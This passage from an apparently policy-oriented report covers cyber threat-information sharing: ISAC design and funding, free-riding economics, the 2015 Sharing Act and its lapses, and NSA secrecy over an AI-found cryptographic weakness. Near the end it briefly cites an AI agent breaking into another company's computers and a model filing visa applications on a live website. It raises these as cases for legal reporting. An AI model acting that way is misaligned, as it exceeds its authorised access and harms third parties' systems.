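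Britain's confirmation carries some weight because GCHQ employs people who can judge such mathematics. But it was not an independent check, since the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe how his staff had tested it. Everyone else has only the word of two allied governments and two companies.

Other findings are easier to verify. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders could check such an attack by running the code against a weakened version of the method and seeing whether it recovered the keys. An attack that makes code-breaking somewhat faster, but still far too slow to carry out,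 is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim. If the December discovery is the harder kind to check, the companies may be unable to demonstrate it without revealing it.

The companies could still have committed to a record by posting a hash of each finding, as Anthropic does for software flaws. The hash would reveal nothing about the method, but the date of posting would reveal a little about the timing, which they also wanted to protect.

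The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most flaws. Moving the Internet to new cryptography takes years, so publishing the method now would give attackers a long head start. Even naming the algorithm would tell them where to look, as the early guess at the DNS flaw showed in 2008.

Withholding the name also encourages speculation. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes several public reactions. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main families of web encryption were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a report that one widely used method was broken, in the cryptographer's technical sense of the word. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, said people were reading too much into the notices. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, fears that the panic will push organisations into a hurried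 change that causes new failures. He also notes that cryptographers who know the details have had to promise silence, so the people best placed to correct the guesses cannot do so.

This embargo also has no announced end date. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but other organisations will take longer. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, which could indicate when it might be safe to publish the details.

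By going to the government first, the developers may also have given up some freedom. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency had reportedly proposed that any further work should require security clearances and give it a "first look" at findings. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the same order, and the summary of *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. NSA may have good reasons, since each new finding is dangerous if it leaks. The companies answered in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

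The lasting risk for AI warnings is that laboratories will become less willing to report. A laboratory that expects disclosure of a dangerous capability to halt its research has a reason to disclose late, or to avoid looking for such capabilities. The NSA also has its own interest in the weaknesses, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of them, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

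### CISA's staff losses and the AI task force

CISA signed the December statement, but its staff fell from about 3,400 when President Trump took office in early 2025 to about 2,400 at the end of that year, after buyouts, layoffs and transfers. Some programmes depended on very few people. One warns organisations that criminals have entered their networks and are about to lock their files. The organisations often have only hours to act. Cybersecurity Dive reported in December 2025 that the employee behind the programme had left.

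The administration's explanation in 2025 was that CISA had strayed from protecting federal networks and infrastructure into policing speech, a reference to its earlier work on election misinformation. The agency is now hiring again. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security checks in November, and that the acting director planned at least 600 more hires. If all of them arrive, CISA will be back near its former size, though new staff will not bring the contacts and experience of those who left.

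CISA still had no confirmed director in late November. Senators from both parties opposed the nominee, Mike LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir. *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) describes his confirmation hearing. The Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin said afterwards that he had failed to make the case for more resources, while CISA's spokesperson defended his technical expertise and leadership. Sabin also quotes a former senior official who said the country had "no cyber leadership team in place".

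In October President Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, which knows them. The task force has since discussed how to get those operators to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

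Others have wanted to give CISA a larger role in AI. Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported in June that officials were considering having the agency scan federal networks with Anthropic's model. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covered an August report that proposed treating the US AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency.

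The White House says it created the task force to strengthen the country's defences. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence and, since November, the acting national cyber director. A senior official told Axios that the three jobs overlap and that Clayton would hold the last one only until the Senate confirms a successor. For now, an intelligence chief leads the government's work with AI companies, although many response teams have avoided this kind of connection to intelligence agencies. The connection was also visible in the December warning, when journalists in London asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, and Whitehouse told them those were questions for NSA.

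## How a sector information-sharing centre works

A company that hesitates to contact an agency with ties to the police or intelligence services may still be willing to warn its competitors if they don't learn its name. Sector centres try to make that possible. They date back to 22 May 1998, when President Clinton signed the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), or PDD-63, which set a national goal of protecting systems the economy depends on, such as banking, power and telecommunications, from deliberate attack. Clinton wanted to hear about problems from the private companies that ran most of these systems, but said the government should regulate only if the market had clearly failed.

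President Clinton's 1998 directive divided the job of warning between two bodies. The FBI would expand one of its units into a National Infrastructure Protection Center, which would warn companies and investigate crimes. Officials would also encourage companies to create their own information sharing and analysis centre, which would collect reports, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to industry and the FBI's centre. Industry would decide the design, but the directive suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and giving the centre "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions". The directive described a single centre for the whole private sector, but each industry set up its own, beginning with the banks in 1999.

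### One report's path through the banks' centre

The banks' centre is the Financial Services ISAC, or FS-ISAC. Suppose staff at a member bank find a malicious file in an email posing as an invoice. They note the file's digital fingerprint, the sender's address and the network address the file tries to reach. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, they can enter these indicators in SHARE, the centre's alert application, or send them by email or secure chat. Submission is voluntary. Members can also report fraud, unpublished software flaws and lessons from past incidents, but a news story counts as a submission only if the bank can connect it to something it experienced itself.

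Software confirms that the sender is a member, extracts the indicators and compares them with commercial databases and earlier reports. Analysts at the centre then assess the submission. These checks work well for an address that other victims have already reported. A new address may match nothing, and readers then depend on the word of a member they cannot identify. The centre does know who that member is, whereas nobody could vouch for the anonymous message about the Morris worm in 1988.

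The alert goes out without the bank's name unless the bank agrees to be identified. Some alerts go only to members in a particular region or line of business. Members can also take an automated feed, which security software can use to block an address before anyone has read about it. FS-ISAC gives a member's information to government partners only with the member's explicit permission, and without its name. Its two liaisons with CISA and two with a programme of Britain's NCSC bring government reports to members.

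Removing the name from a report protects a bank fairly well among thousands of others. It would protect an AI developer less in an AI-ISAC with only a few large laboratories, where members might guess whose model had misbehaved.

Each item also carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colours that show how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, the association of response teams, maintains the protocol and released the current version in 2022, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol*. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

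| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who received it directly, such as those present at a meeting |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation only |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

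The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask. If an FS-ISAC member forgets to choose, the centre treats the item as AMBER. Its rules still use WHITE, the old name for CLEAR. They also define AMBER more narrowly than FIRST does, so a person who handles warnings from several sources has to remember which definition applies. FS-ISAC members may share AMBER items with their own staff and with contractors bound to secrecy, but not with clients. On a plain reading, a security firm that looks after several small credit unions could warn them about an AMBER item under FIRST's definition but not under FS-ISAC's.

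FS-ISAC's members accept the labels by contract and remain bound after they leave, but the labels are not law, and a court can still order a member to hand information over. The centre asks for notice of such orders so that it has a chance to object. FIRST says that the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, which is a concern for city and state governments that must answer public records requests.

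### Membership, fees and staff

FS-ISAC vets each organisation before giving its staff accounts. Only regulated financial firms and their trade associations can be full members. Security vendors join on separate terms and cannot use SHARE or the chat. Regulators cannot use the channels either, but the centre can authorise individual regulatory staff who need the information to protect their agency's systems. Each member names a contact who must tell the centre immediately when a colleague with an account leaves. To stay within competition law, the centre bars members from discussing prices or business plans, and its board can expel those who do.

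Dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which FS-ISAC judges by measures such as assets and revenue. In 2004 they ranged from nothing to $49,950 a year, according to *FS/ISAC a good deal for financial services security* (CU Times, 2004). The free tier included urgent alerts and an anonymous portal for reporting incidents. Firms in higher tiers still get more access. In 2025 a firm in the lowest tier received four accounts on SHARE and a Tier 1 firm received 100, according to FS-ISAC.

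Health-ISAC, the centre for hospitals, drug makers and other health organisations, charges members by revenue and gives every tier the same benefits. On a price list from about 2024, organisations with revenue under $100 million paid $2,400 a year and those with more than $100 billion paid $95,000. A clinic with $5 million in revenue would have paid about 0.05% of it, roughly 500 times the share a $100 billion company would have paid. On another of the centre's price lists, non-profits paid half.

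The money pays mainly for analysts to judge submissions and write reports, and for staff to recruit members and teach them to use the tools. The centre for state and local governments also runs a 24-hour security operations centre.

### Four ways of paying for a centre

FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC depend largely on voluntary payments from their members. The electricity and government centres show how other sources of funding affect a centre.

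| Centre | Main source of money | Duty to take part | Connection with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC (finance) | Member dues | None | Keeps regulators out of its channels |
| E-ISAC (electricity) | Charges that utilities pass on to customers | Operators of important grid facilities must report some incidents to it | Belongs to the body that enforces grid security standards |
| Health-ISAC (health) | Member dues | None | Private non-profit |
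| MS-ISAC (state and local government) | Federal money until September 2025; now mainly member fees | None | Its members are governments |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, runs E-ISAC. The centre therefore has steady funding, and utilities pay no separate fee to join. But utilities have a reason to be careful about what they tell the centre, because NERC can fine them. In 2019 it fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards. Rules forbid E-ISAC's staff from sharing members' information with NERC's enforcement staff, but members have to trust that the two groups stay separate within one organisation.

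Mandatory reporting has not always produced many reports. NERC counted no reportable cyber incidents in 2016. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, thought the definition of a reportable incident was too narrow and in 2018 ordered NERC to include attempted break-ins.

### MS-ISAC after federal funding

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, runs the Multi-State ISAC for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and membership was free for two decades. On 6 March 2025 the federal government cancelled funding for ten categories of the centre's work, including threat analysis and help with incidents, according to CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. CIS replaced the lost funding with its own money, at roughly $1 million a month. The rest of the federal funding ended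 on 30 September.

GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that the government considered the centre redundant with other federal programmes and had changed its priorities. CISA offers local governments free tools and advice, but its staff losses that year left it poorly placed to take over the centre's work.

CIS moved to paid membership, with fees based on each government's budget. The following figures for the new model are from mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

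| | 30 September 2025 | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member organisations | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |

The centre had lost about 70% of its members. Fifteen of the remaining states also paid for their local governments, which made up 2,895 of the member organisations. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not worth the price. Connecticut paid for membership but told Cybersecurity Dive that it might not be able to continue.

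CIS describes the same period as growth. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee (2026) celebrates passing 5,000 members, counting only those who joined under the paid model. CIS chief executive John Gilligan called it a "huge success" to have kept almost half the states at such short notice. A free list overstates how many people use a service, and some of the 18,574 probably did little more than receive emails, but price, rather than lack of interest, seems to have kept many out. Even free access does not ensure that local offices sign up. Texas's statewide deal made more than 6,000 organisations eligible for free membership, but all fifteen state deals together had brought in fewer than half that number.

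Organisations outside the centre still get some of its work. CIS publishes advisories within about 72 hours of sending them to members. It also publishes versions of its analytical reports with the restricted parts removed, but only about two weeks after members get them, a long delay if criminals are already inside a city's network.

The federal government has since reopened a smaller source of money. On 16 June 2026 the emergency management agency FEMA told state and local governments that they could spend cybersecurity grants on individual CIS services but not on membership that bundled them (Center for Internet Security, *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*, 2026). CIS later announced that grants could pay for membership too (*Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore direct funding.

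### The attacks on bank websites

In September 2012 a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic from hijacked computers, so that customers could not log in. The attacks continued in waves into 2013. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over a campaign that had hit 46 companies, most of them financial firms, on at least 176 days.

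The attackers announced their plans online, so FS-ISAC's alert cannot have been the main way the targeted banks learned of the danger. The attackers named Bank of America on 18 September, and its website faltered that day. FS-ISAC raised its threat level from "elevated" to "high" on 19 September, while customers of JPMorgan Chase were having trouble. Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC came under attack the following week, after another public post named them.

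Its technical exchanges were probably more useful. The attackers used similar methods on one bank after another, so engineers at one bank could describe the hostile traffic, and the filters that stopped it, to engineers at banks that would be attacked next. Few problems suit a sharing centre better, because the second bank can copy the first one's defence within hours and neither reveals anything its customers would object to.

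The centre's contribution is difficult to separate from everyone else's. Banks also bought protection from specialist firms and worked with their Internet providers, and federal agencies supplied the addresses of hijacked computers. Keynote Systems, a firm that monitors websites, counted 249 hours of downtime at large US banks over six weeks in early 2013, up from 140 hours in the same weeks a year earlier. The attacks had become more powerful over that year, so the increase does not show that sharing failed. There seems to be no public comparison of banks that used the centre's information with banks that did not.

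T-Mobile found signs of SIM boxes, devices full of SIM cards that criminals use to send spam that is hard to block. A box may be on one company's network and the computer controlling it on another's, so neither company sees the whole operation. T-Mobile described the signs to other carriers, which then found and blocked boxes of their own. According to Cybersecurity Dive, carriers share such findings partly through their ISAC and partly through direct contacts. Sharing clearly helped, but here too the engineers might have done it without a centre.

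### Who contributes and who can use the results

Members can benefit from other firms' reports without filing any, and the centres' arrangements suggest that many do. FS-ISAC considers users' records of sharing when it chooses members of the committees that set its threat levels. US banks and credit unions with under $1 billion in assets can choose a form of participation designed for receiving information, which gives them critical alerts but no access to the member platforms.

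MS-ISAC's loss of members was an unplanned test of how much the average member contributed. The centre collects data from about 400,000 protected devices, nearly 1,100 network sensors and a service that blocks malicious web addresses. Roughly 70% of the members had gone by June, but Gilligan said the quality of the information had held up, and all three sources had dipped only slightly. Most of those who left had presumably contributed little. The test is imperfect because CIS had only just begun to remove thousands of localities that had neither cancelled nor paid, and some of their sensors may still have been running. Much of the data also reaches the centre automatically, so it is weak evidence of who would take the trouble to write up an incident.

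Small organisations often cannot use the information they receive. A list of hostile addresses helps only if someone can load it into a firewall and deal with the false alarms. A federal task force found in 2017 that most health care providers had no full-time, qualified security staff. When CIS began removing localities that were not paying for MS-ISAC, it started with those that made little use of its services. CIS's latest attempt to address this is a pilot with OpenAI, which StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) describes as a response to growing threats and thin staffing in state and local governments.

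Large firms tend to form smaller groups. FS-ISAC holds a monthly meeting where chief security officers can speak in confidence, but only firms in its upper tiers can attend (FS-ISAC). In 2016 eight of the largest US banks set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, under FS-ISAC, to work more closely with one another and with the government. They had a reasonable case, since an attack on any of the eight could disrupt the whole financial system and people speak more freely in a small group. But other banks may hear less, or hear it later, if the best-informed members hold their most sensitive discussions there.

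### The telecom companies' private centre

The telecommunications ISAC was unusual from the start because the government ran it, whereas PDD-63 had described a private centre. NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, records that the government had run a coordinating centre for the industry since 1984, and that this centre became the sector's ISAC in early 2000. The centre is now part of CISA and has more than 85 participants, according to Security Boulevard's *Major US Telecom Providers Form C2 ISAC to Coordinate Cyber Threat Sharing* (2026).

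On 19 May 2026 AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced a separate non-profit, the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC (AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026)). Its board consists of the companies' chief information security officers, and government agencies do not take part in its discussions. The immediate cause was Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, which had pushed the carriers to share information directly with one another.

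Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer and a member of the board, told Cybersecurity Dive that some companies had hesitated to share sensitive data with the older centre because it was inside the government. He said companies review information more carefully before sharing it with public bodies, and that they had held back signs of apparently minor activity that turned out to be "actually tethered to bigger activity". Among themselves, he said, companies could be "a little more raw and early".

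This explanation comes from a founder, and companies with reason to fear regulators or lawsuits over Salt Typhoon would also prefer to share information privately. But his point about minor signs is plausible whatever the motive. Early evidence of an intrusion is usually ambiguous, and a company that waits until it is sure before telling anyone loses most of the time a warning could save.

The companies also doubted that they could rely on Washington. The administration had closed the advisory framework that let industry and government talk candidly, and Clancy urged it to create a replacement quickly. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026), published the same month, described another group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, that wanted to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. The legal protection for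 sharing information was also uncertain, and now rests on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

The eight founding companies will stay in the older centre, which also handles physical hazards such as storms. They plan to discuss incidents privately before sending the useful parts to federal agencies, directly or through that centre, so they will decide what the government and the smaller carriers hear, and when. Clancy accepted that the new body would not be fully effective until it had more members, but as of May it had set no timetable for admitting them.

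## Why firms share or stay silent

When a firm reports an attack, most of the benefit goes to other firms. A bank that warns its rivals about a malicious file has already dealt with that file, while the rivals can block it before it arrives. The bank also has to write the warning and deal with whatever trouble follows from admitting that intruders reached its systems. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them contributed, but each does better still by leaving the work to the others.

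### Ten firms and the price of a report

Suppose ten firms belong to a sharing centre, and in each period every firm learns something the others could use. A report costs its sender 4 and is worth 1 to each of the other nine firms. If all ten report, each pays 4 and receives 9, which leaves it 5 better off than if nobody reported.

In a single period nobody will report. Whatever the other nine do, a firm is better off by 4 if it keeps quiet.

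Repetition can change this if the centre punishes silence. Suppose it expels any firm that failed to report in the previous period. A silent firm then collects 9 once and nothing afterwards, whereas a firm that reports collects 5 in every period. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. A gain of 5 in every period is worth 5/(1 − *w*) today, which is at least 9 when *w* is 4/9 or more. In general, *w* has to be at least the cost of a report divided by what a silent firm receives when all the others report.

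| Firms | Cost of a report | Gain to each firm if all report | Lowest weight at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.10 |

If the cost of reporting fell to 0.5, almost any firm that expected to be in business next period would report. Shrinking the group weakens the incentive to report, because each member can expect fewer reports from the others. With five firms and a cost of 4, nobody gains even if everyone reports. An exchange among a handful of AI laboratories would face this difficulty unless each report were worth much more to its readers, which it might be.

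The example leaves out several things, most of which make sharing harder. The centre has to know that a silent firm had something to report, but a bank that sends nothing may have had no incidents. If the centre catches a silent firm only one time in ten, the weight needed with ten firms and a cost of 4 rises from 0.44 to 0.89. Members may also be reluctant to expel anyone. Without the tenth firm, the remaining nine gain 4 each instead of 5, so they would rather forgive it, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little to fear. FS-ISAC considers sharing records when it chooses committee members, which is a much milder penalty than expulsion.

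The cost of reporting also varies, rather than staying at 4 as in the example. A report usually takes an hour or two of an analyst's time and, very rarely, leads to a ruinous lawsuit. Two firms with the same average cost may therefore behave differently if one is more afraid of a lawsuit. The sender in the example also gets nothing back for its own report, but in practice a bank that describes a strange file may hear from another member what the file does.

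### Free riding when reports cost nothing

Firms might not share information even if reporting were free. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data, such as customer records. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. More spending makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns, and the firm stops when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. Each firm also shares some fraction of its security work, which lowers the other firm's risk. The model assumes that sharing costs the sender nothing, so it leaves out legal fees and harm from leaks.

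In the simplest version, each dollar of work a partner shares replaces a dollar of the firm's own. Suppose each firm would spend $10 alone. If both share a quarter of their work, each can spend $8 and have the same protection, because a quarter of the partner's $8 supplies the missing $2. If the first firm then stops sharing, the second has to go back to spending $10. A quarter of that reaches the first firm, which now needs to spend only $7.50. The first firm has saved $0.50 by breaking the agreement, and the second gets nothing for continuing to share. Once the second stops too, both are back at $10.

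Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. Strictly, a firm whose partner shares nothing is indifferent, because sharing costs it nothing, but even a tiny cost would make it prefer not to share. A firm that shares generously lets its partner spend less on security, which leaves the partner with less to share in return. This motive for silence differs from the one in the ten-firm example.

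Enforced sharing would always lower each firm's total expected costs, but it would not always improve security. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that starts to receive shared information cuts its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still comes out ahead because it saves more than the extra risk costs it. Its customers may not, since the model counts only the two firms' losses. A government that promotes sharing to protect the public therefore cannot assume that security improves when members spend less on it.

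The paper also proposes a remedy in which the centre charges each member for the losses other members suffer, and pays back a fixed sum equal to the losses those others would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each firm would then bear the full effect of its silence, and on average the charges and payments would cancel out. The centre would have to verify every member's losses and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. Firms also seem unlikely to accept paying for a competitor's losses. Gordon and colleagues mention simpler possibilities, including subsidies tied to how much a member shares and cheaper insurance backed by the government, but do not analyse them. They also warn that a badly designed payment could encourage breaches.

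They had little evidence to test the model against. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. Free riding could explain these results, but fear of legal trouble could explain them just as well.

### Competitors and customers

Gordon and colleagues assumed that a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other. But they note that a firm that gains customers when its rival suffers a breach has a further reason to withhold useful information.

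*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added competition to the model and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares risks losing sales if news of its breaches gets out, known in the paper as leakage costs. Leaks of shared information were a concern at the time. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT/CC, complaining that the centre had passed details of flaws to third parties who might be its competitors. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT/CC and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

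In this model, firms gain from sharing because customers who know that firms are cooperating on security trust the products more and buy more of them. Sharing by one firm then encourages the other to share and invest rather than free ride. Larger firms share more, because an improvement in security is worth more to a firm with more sales. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes, even though close rivals might seem to have the most to hide. This is because sharing makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival charges more for it and the first firm can raise its own price.

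These results assume that customers reward firms for sharing, and without that reward no firm in the model shares anything. The assumption is plausible for makers of security software who sell to large corporations, the example Gal-Or and Ghose give. It looks weaker for banks or hospitals, because outsiders see little of what passes through an ISAC and few people choose a bank by its record of reporting. The incentive to share also weakens if security costs rise with a firm's sales, because sharing then lowers a rival's costs and makes it more likely to cut prices.

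The two papers agree that firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose add that a centre that coordinated its members' choices would do better than the market but still fall short of what is best for society, because it would look after the industry's profits and ignore the gain to customers. They also warn that members could use their meetings to agree on prices, which could leave customers worse off. They recommend a law that would allow a centre to coordinate sharing but forbid collusion on prices.

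### What a report can cost its sender

In both models, firms know exactly what sharing will cost them, but a real firm has to ask its lawyers, who have several reasons to advise against it.

A written report records what the firm knew and when, and customers or shareholders who sue can ask a court for it. If the report draws on an investigation that the firm's lawyers commissioned, sending it to outsiders may end the firm's right to keep the investigation confidential. The data may include customers' email or network addresses, which privacy laws protect. A regulator who reads the report may open an inquiry, a worry utilities also have about E-ISAC. Anything sent to a government agency might become public through a records request. Competitors who share information may also worry about antitrust law, although the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly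 designed exchanges of technical threat data were unlikely to break it.

Reporting a breach can also damage a firm's reputation. Gordon and colleagues cite research that found significant falls in some firms' market value after breaches. Statutes can do little to limit this damage except make reports less likely to leak.

### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to reduce the legal risks of sharing. Its protections cover threat indicators and defensive measures. Threat indicators are what ISAC members exchange, and the Act defines them broadly enough to include methods of defeating a security control. Defensive measures are steps that detect or block an attack. Sharing is voluntary, and firms may share either kind of material with each other or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose.

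The Act gives legal protection to firms that follow its rules. Nobody can sue them for sharing information or for monitoring their own systems to find it. Sharing among competitors does not break antitrust law, though the Act still forbids price-fixing, much as Gal-Or and Ghose had recommended. Information a firm gives the government is exempt from public-records requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege. Regulators cannot base enforcement against a firm's lawful activities on this information, but they may use it to write general security rules.

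Before sharing threat information, a firm has to remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. When it shares with the federal government, it generally gets protection from lawsuits only if it uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so it may not be protected if one of its engineers emails a friend at the FBI instead.

The Act also leaves the largest legal risk in place, because it covers the sharing of information about a breach but not the breach itself. If a hospital carelessly loses patients' records and then sends other hospitals a complete set of indicators, the patients can still sue it for the carelessness. An account of who ignored which warning, and why, may contain few indicators, though it could be the most useful information for other hospitals.

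The Act fits some kinds of news about AI systems better than others. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) summarises the legal definition of a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of such a system. An agent breaking into another company's computers would probably meet that definition. A model filing visa applications on a live website, as in the earlier case, might not, since the State Department reported no compromise. A laboratory reporting the second case to its competitors could be less sure that the Act covered it.

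*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, written by lawyers in September 2026, says it is unclear whether the Act covers everything a company might do through Gold Eagle, even for software flaws. It advises companies to look for protection in the terms of participation as well.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. It has since extended the Act three times, each time in a funding bill and for less than a year.

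| Measure | In force from | Act expires |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 18 December 2015 | 30 September 2025 |
| Bill to reopen the government | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Consolidated Appropriations Act | 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Public Law 119-103 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The first gap lasted six weeks, during a government shutdown, and the second a few days. Information that firms had shared before the Act expired kept its protection. The February law also applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This helped firms that had kept sharing during the gaps, but in October 2025 they could not have known that Congress would do it, and a cautious lawyer would have told them to stop sharing.

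Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) argues that companies planning long-term sharing cannot tell whether they may rely on the Act. In the ten-firm example, a report would cost 0.5 while the law was in force and 4 while it was not. If the firms gave the next period a weight of 0.3, they would share while the law was in force and stop once it lapsed. If they expected it to lapse, some might leave earlier, because the threat of expulsion deters only firms that expect the exchange to continue.

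Most people involved in the dispute seem to want the Act renewed. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 2 November that 35 industry groups had asked Congress to extend it. Industries including banking and utilities wanted the protections to run through 2035 and hoped to attach the extension to the annual defence bill. The House's version of that bill included an extension, but the Senate's draft did not.

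The main obstacle to renewing the Act is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for homeland security. He has promised to block renewal unless Congress also bars the agency CISA from any work to counter online disinformation. The Record points out that the Act and the agency have the same initials but are not directly linked. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2025 that the agency's role had nonetheless become central to the debate over the Act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) found the two sides no closer in October.

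The House passed the latest extension of the Act by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, as part of a bill to keep the government funded (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*). The margin is weak evidence of support for the Act, because members were voting mainly on whether to avoid a shutdown. As of 23 November, Congress had not renewed the Act beyond 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The AI task force's November talks on reporting attacks without fear of legal consequences created no new protection either, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

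### Private meetings with the government

The Sharing Act deals mostly with technical data. Executives and officials also need to discuss matters such as which substations would be hardest to replace, and they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2006 and closed it in March 2025. This is the framework the telephone companies were missing when they formed their private centre.

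CIPAC's main legal advantage was privacy. A 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, generally requires groups that advise the federal government to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their records available. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act allows the secretary to exempt an advisory committee from those requirements, and the department did so for CIPAC in a 2006 notice. Company executives could then describe weaknesses to officials in private.

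In mid-2026 the department announced a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience: Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of council. The first brings together the operators and government bodies of one sector, as CIPAC did. The others cover threats that cross sectors, problems of a particular region, and industries that fit no existing sector. AI developers might find a place in the last kind. The framework will run for two years at first, and the secretary can extend it.

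Accounts of what companies lost in the change call for some caution. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* summarises a press report that CIPAC had given participants liability protection so they could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and that the ANCHOR-CI filing omitted this protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government had to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

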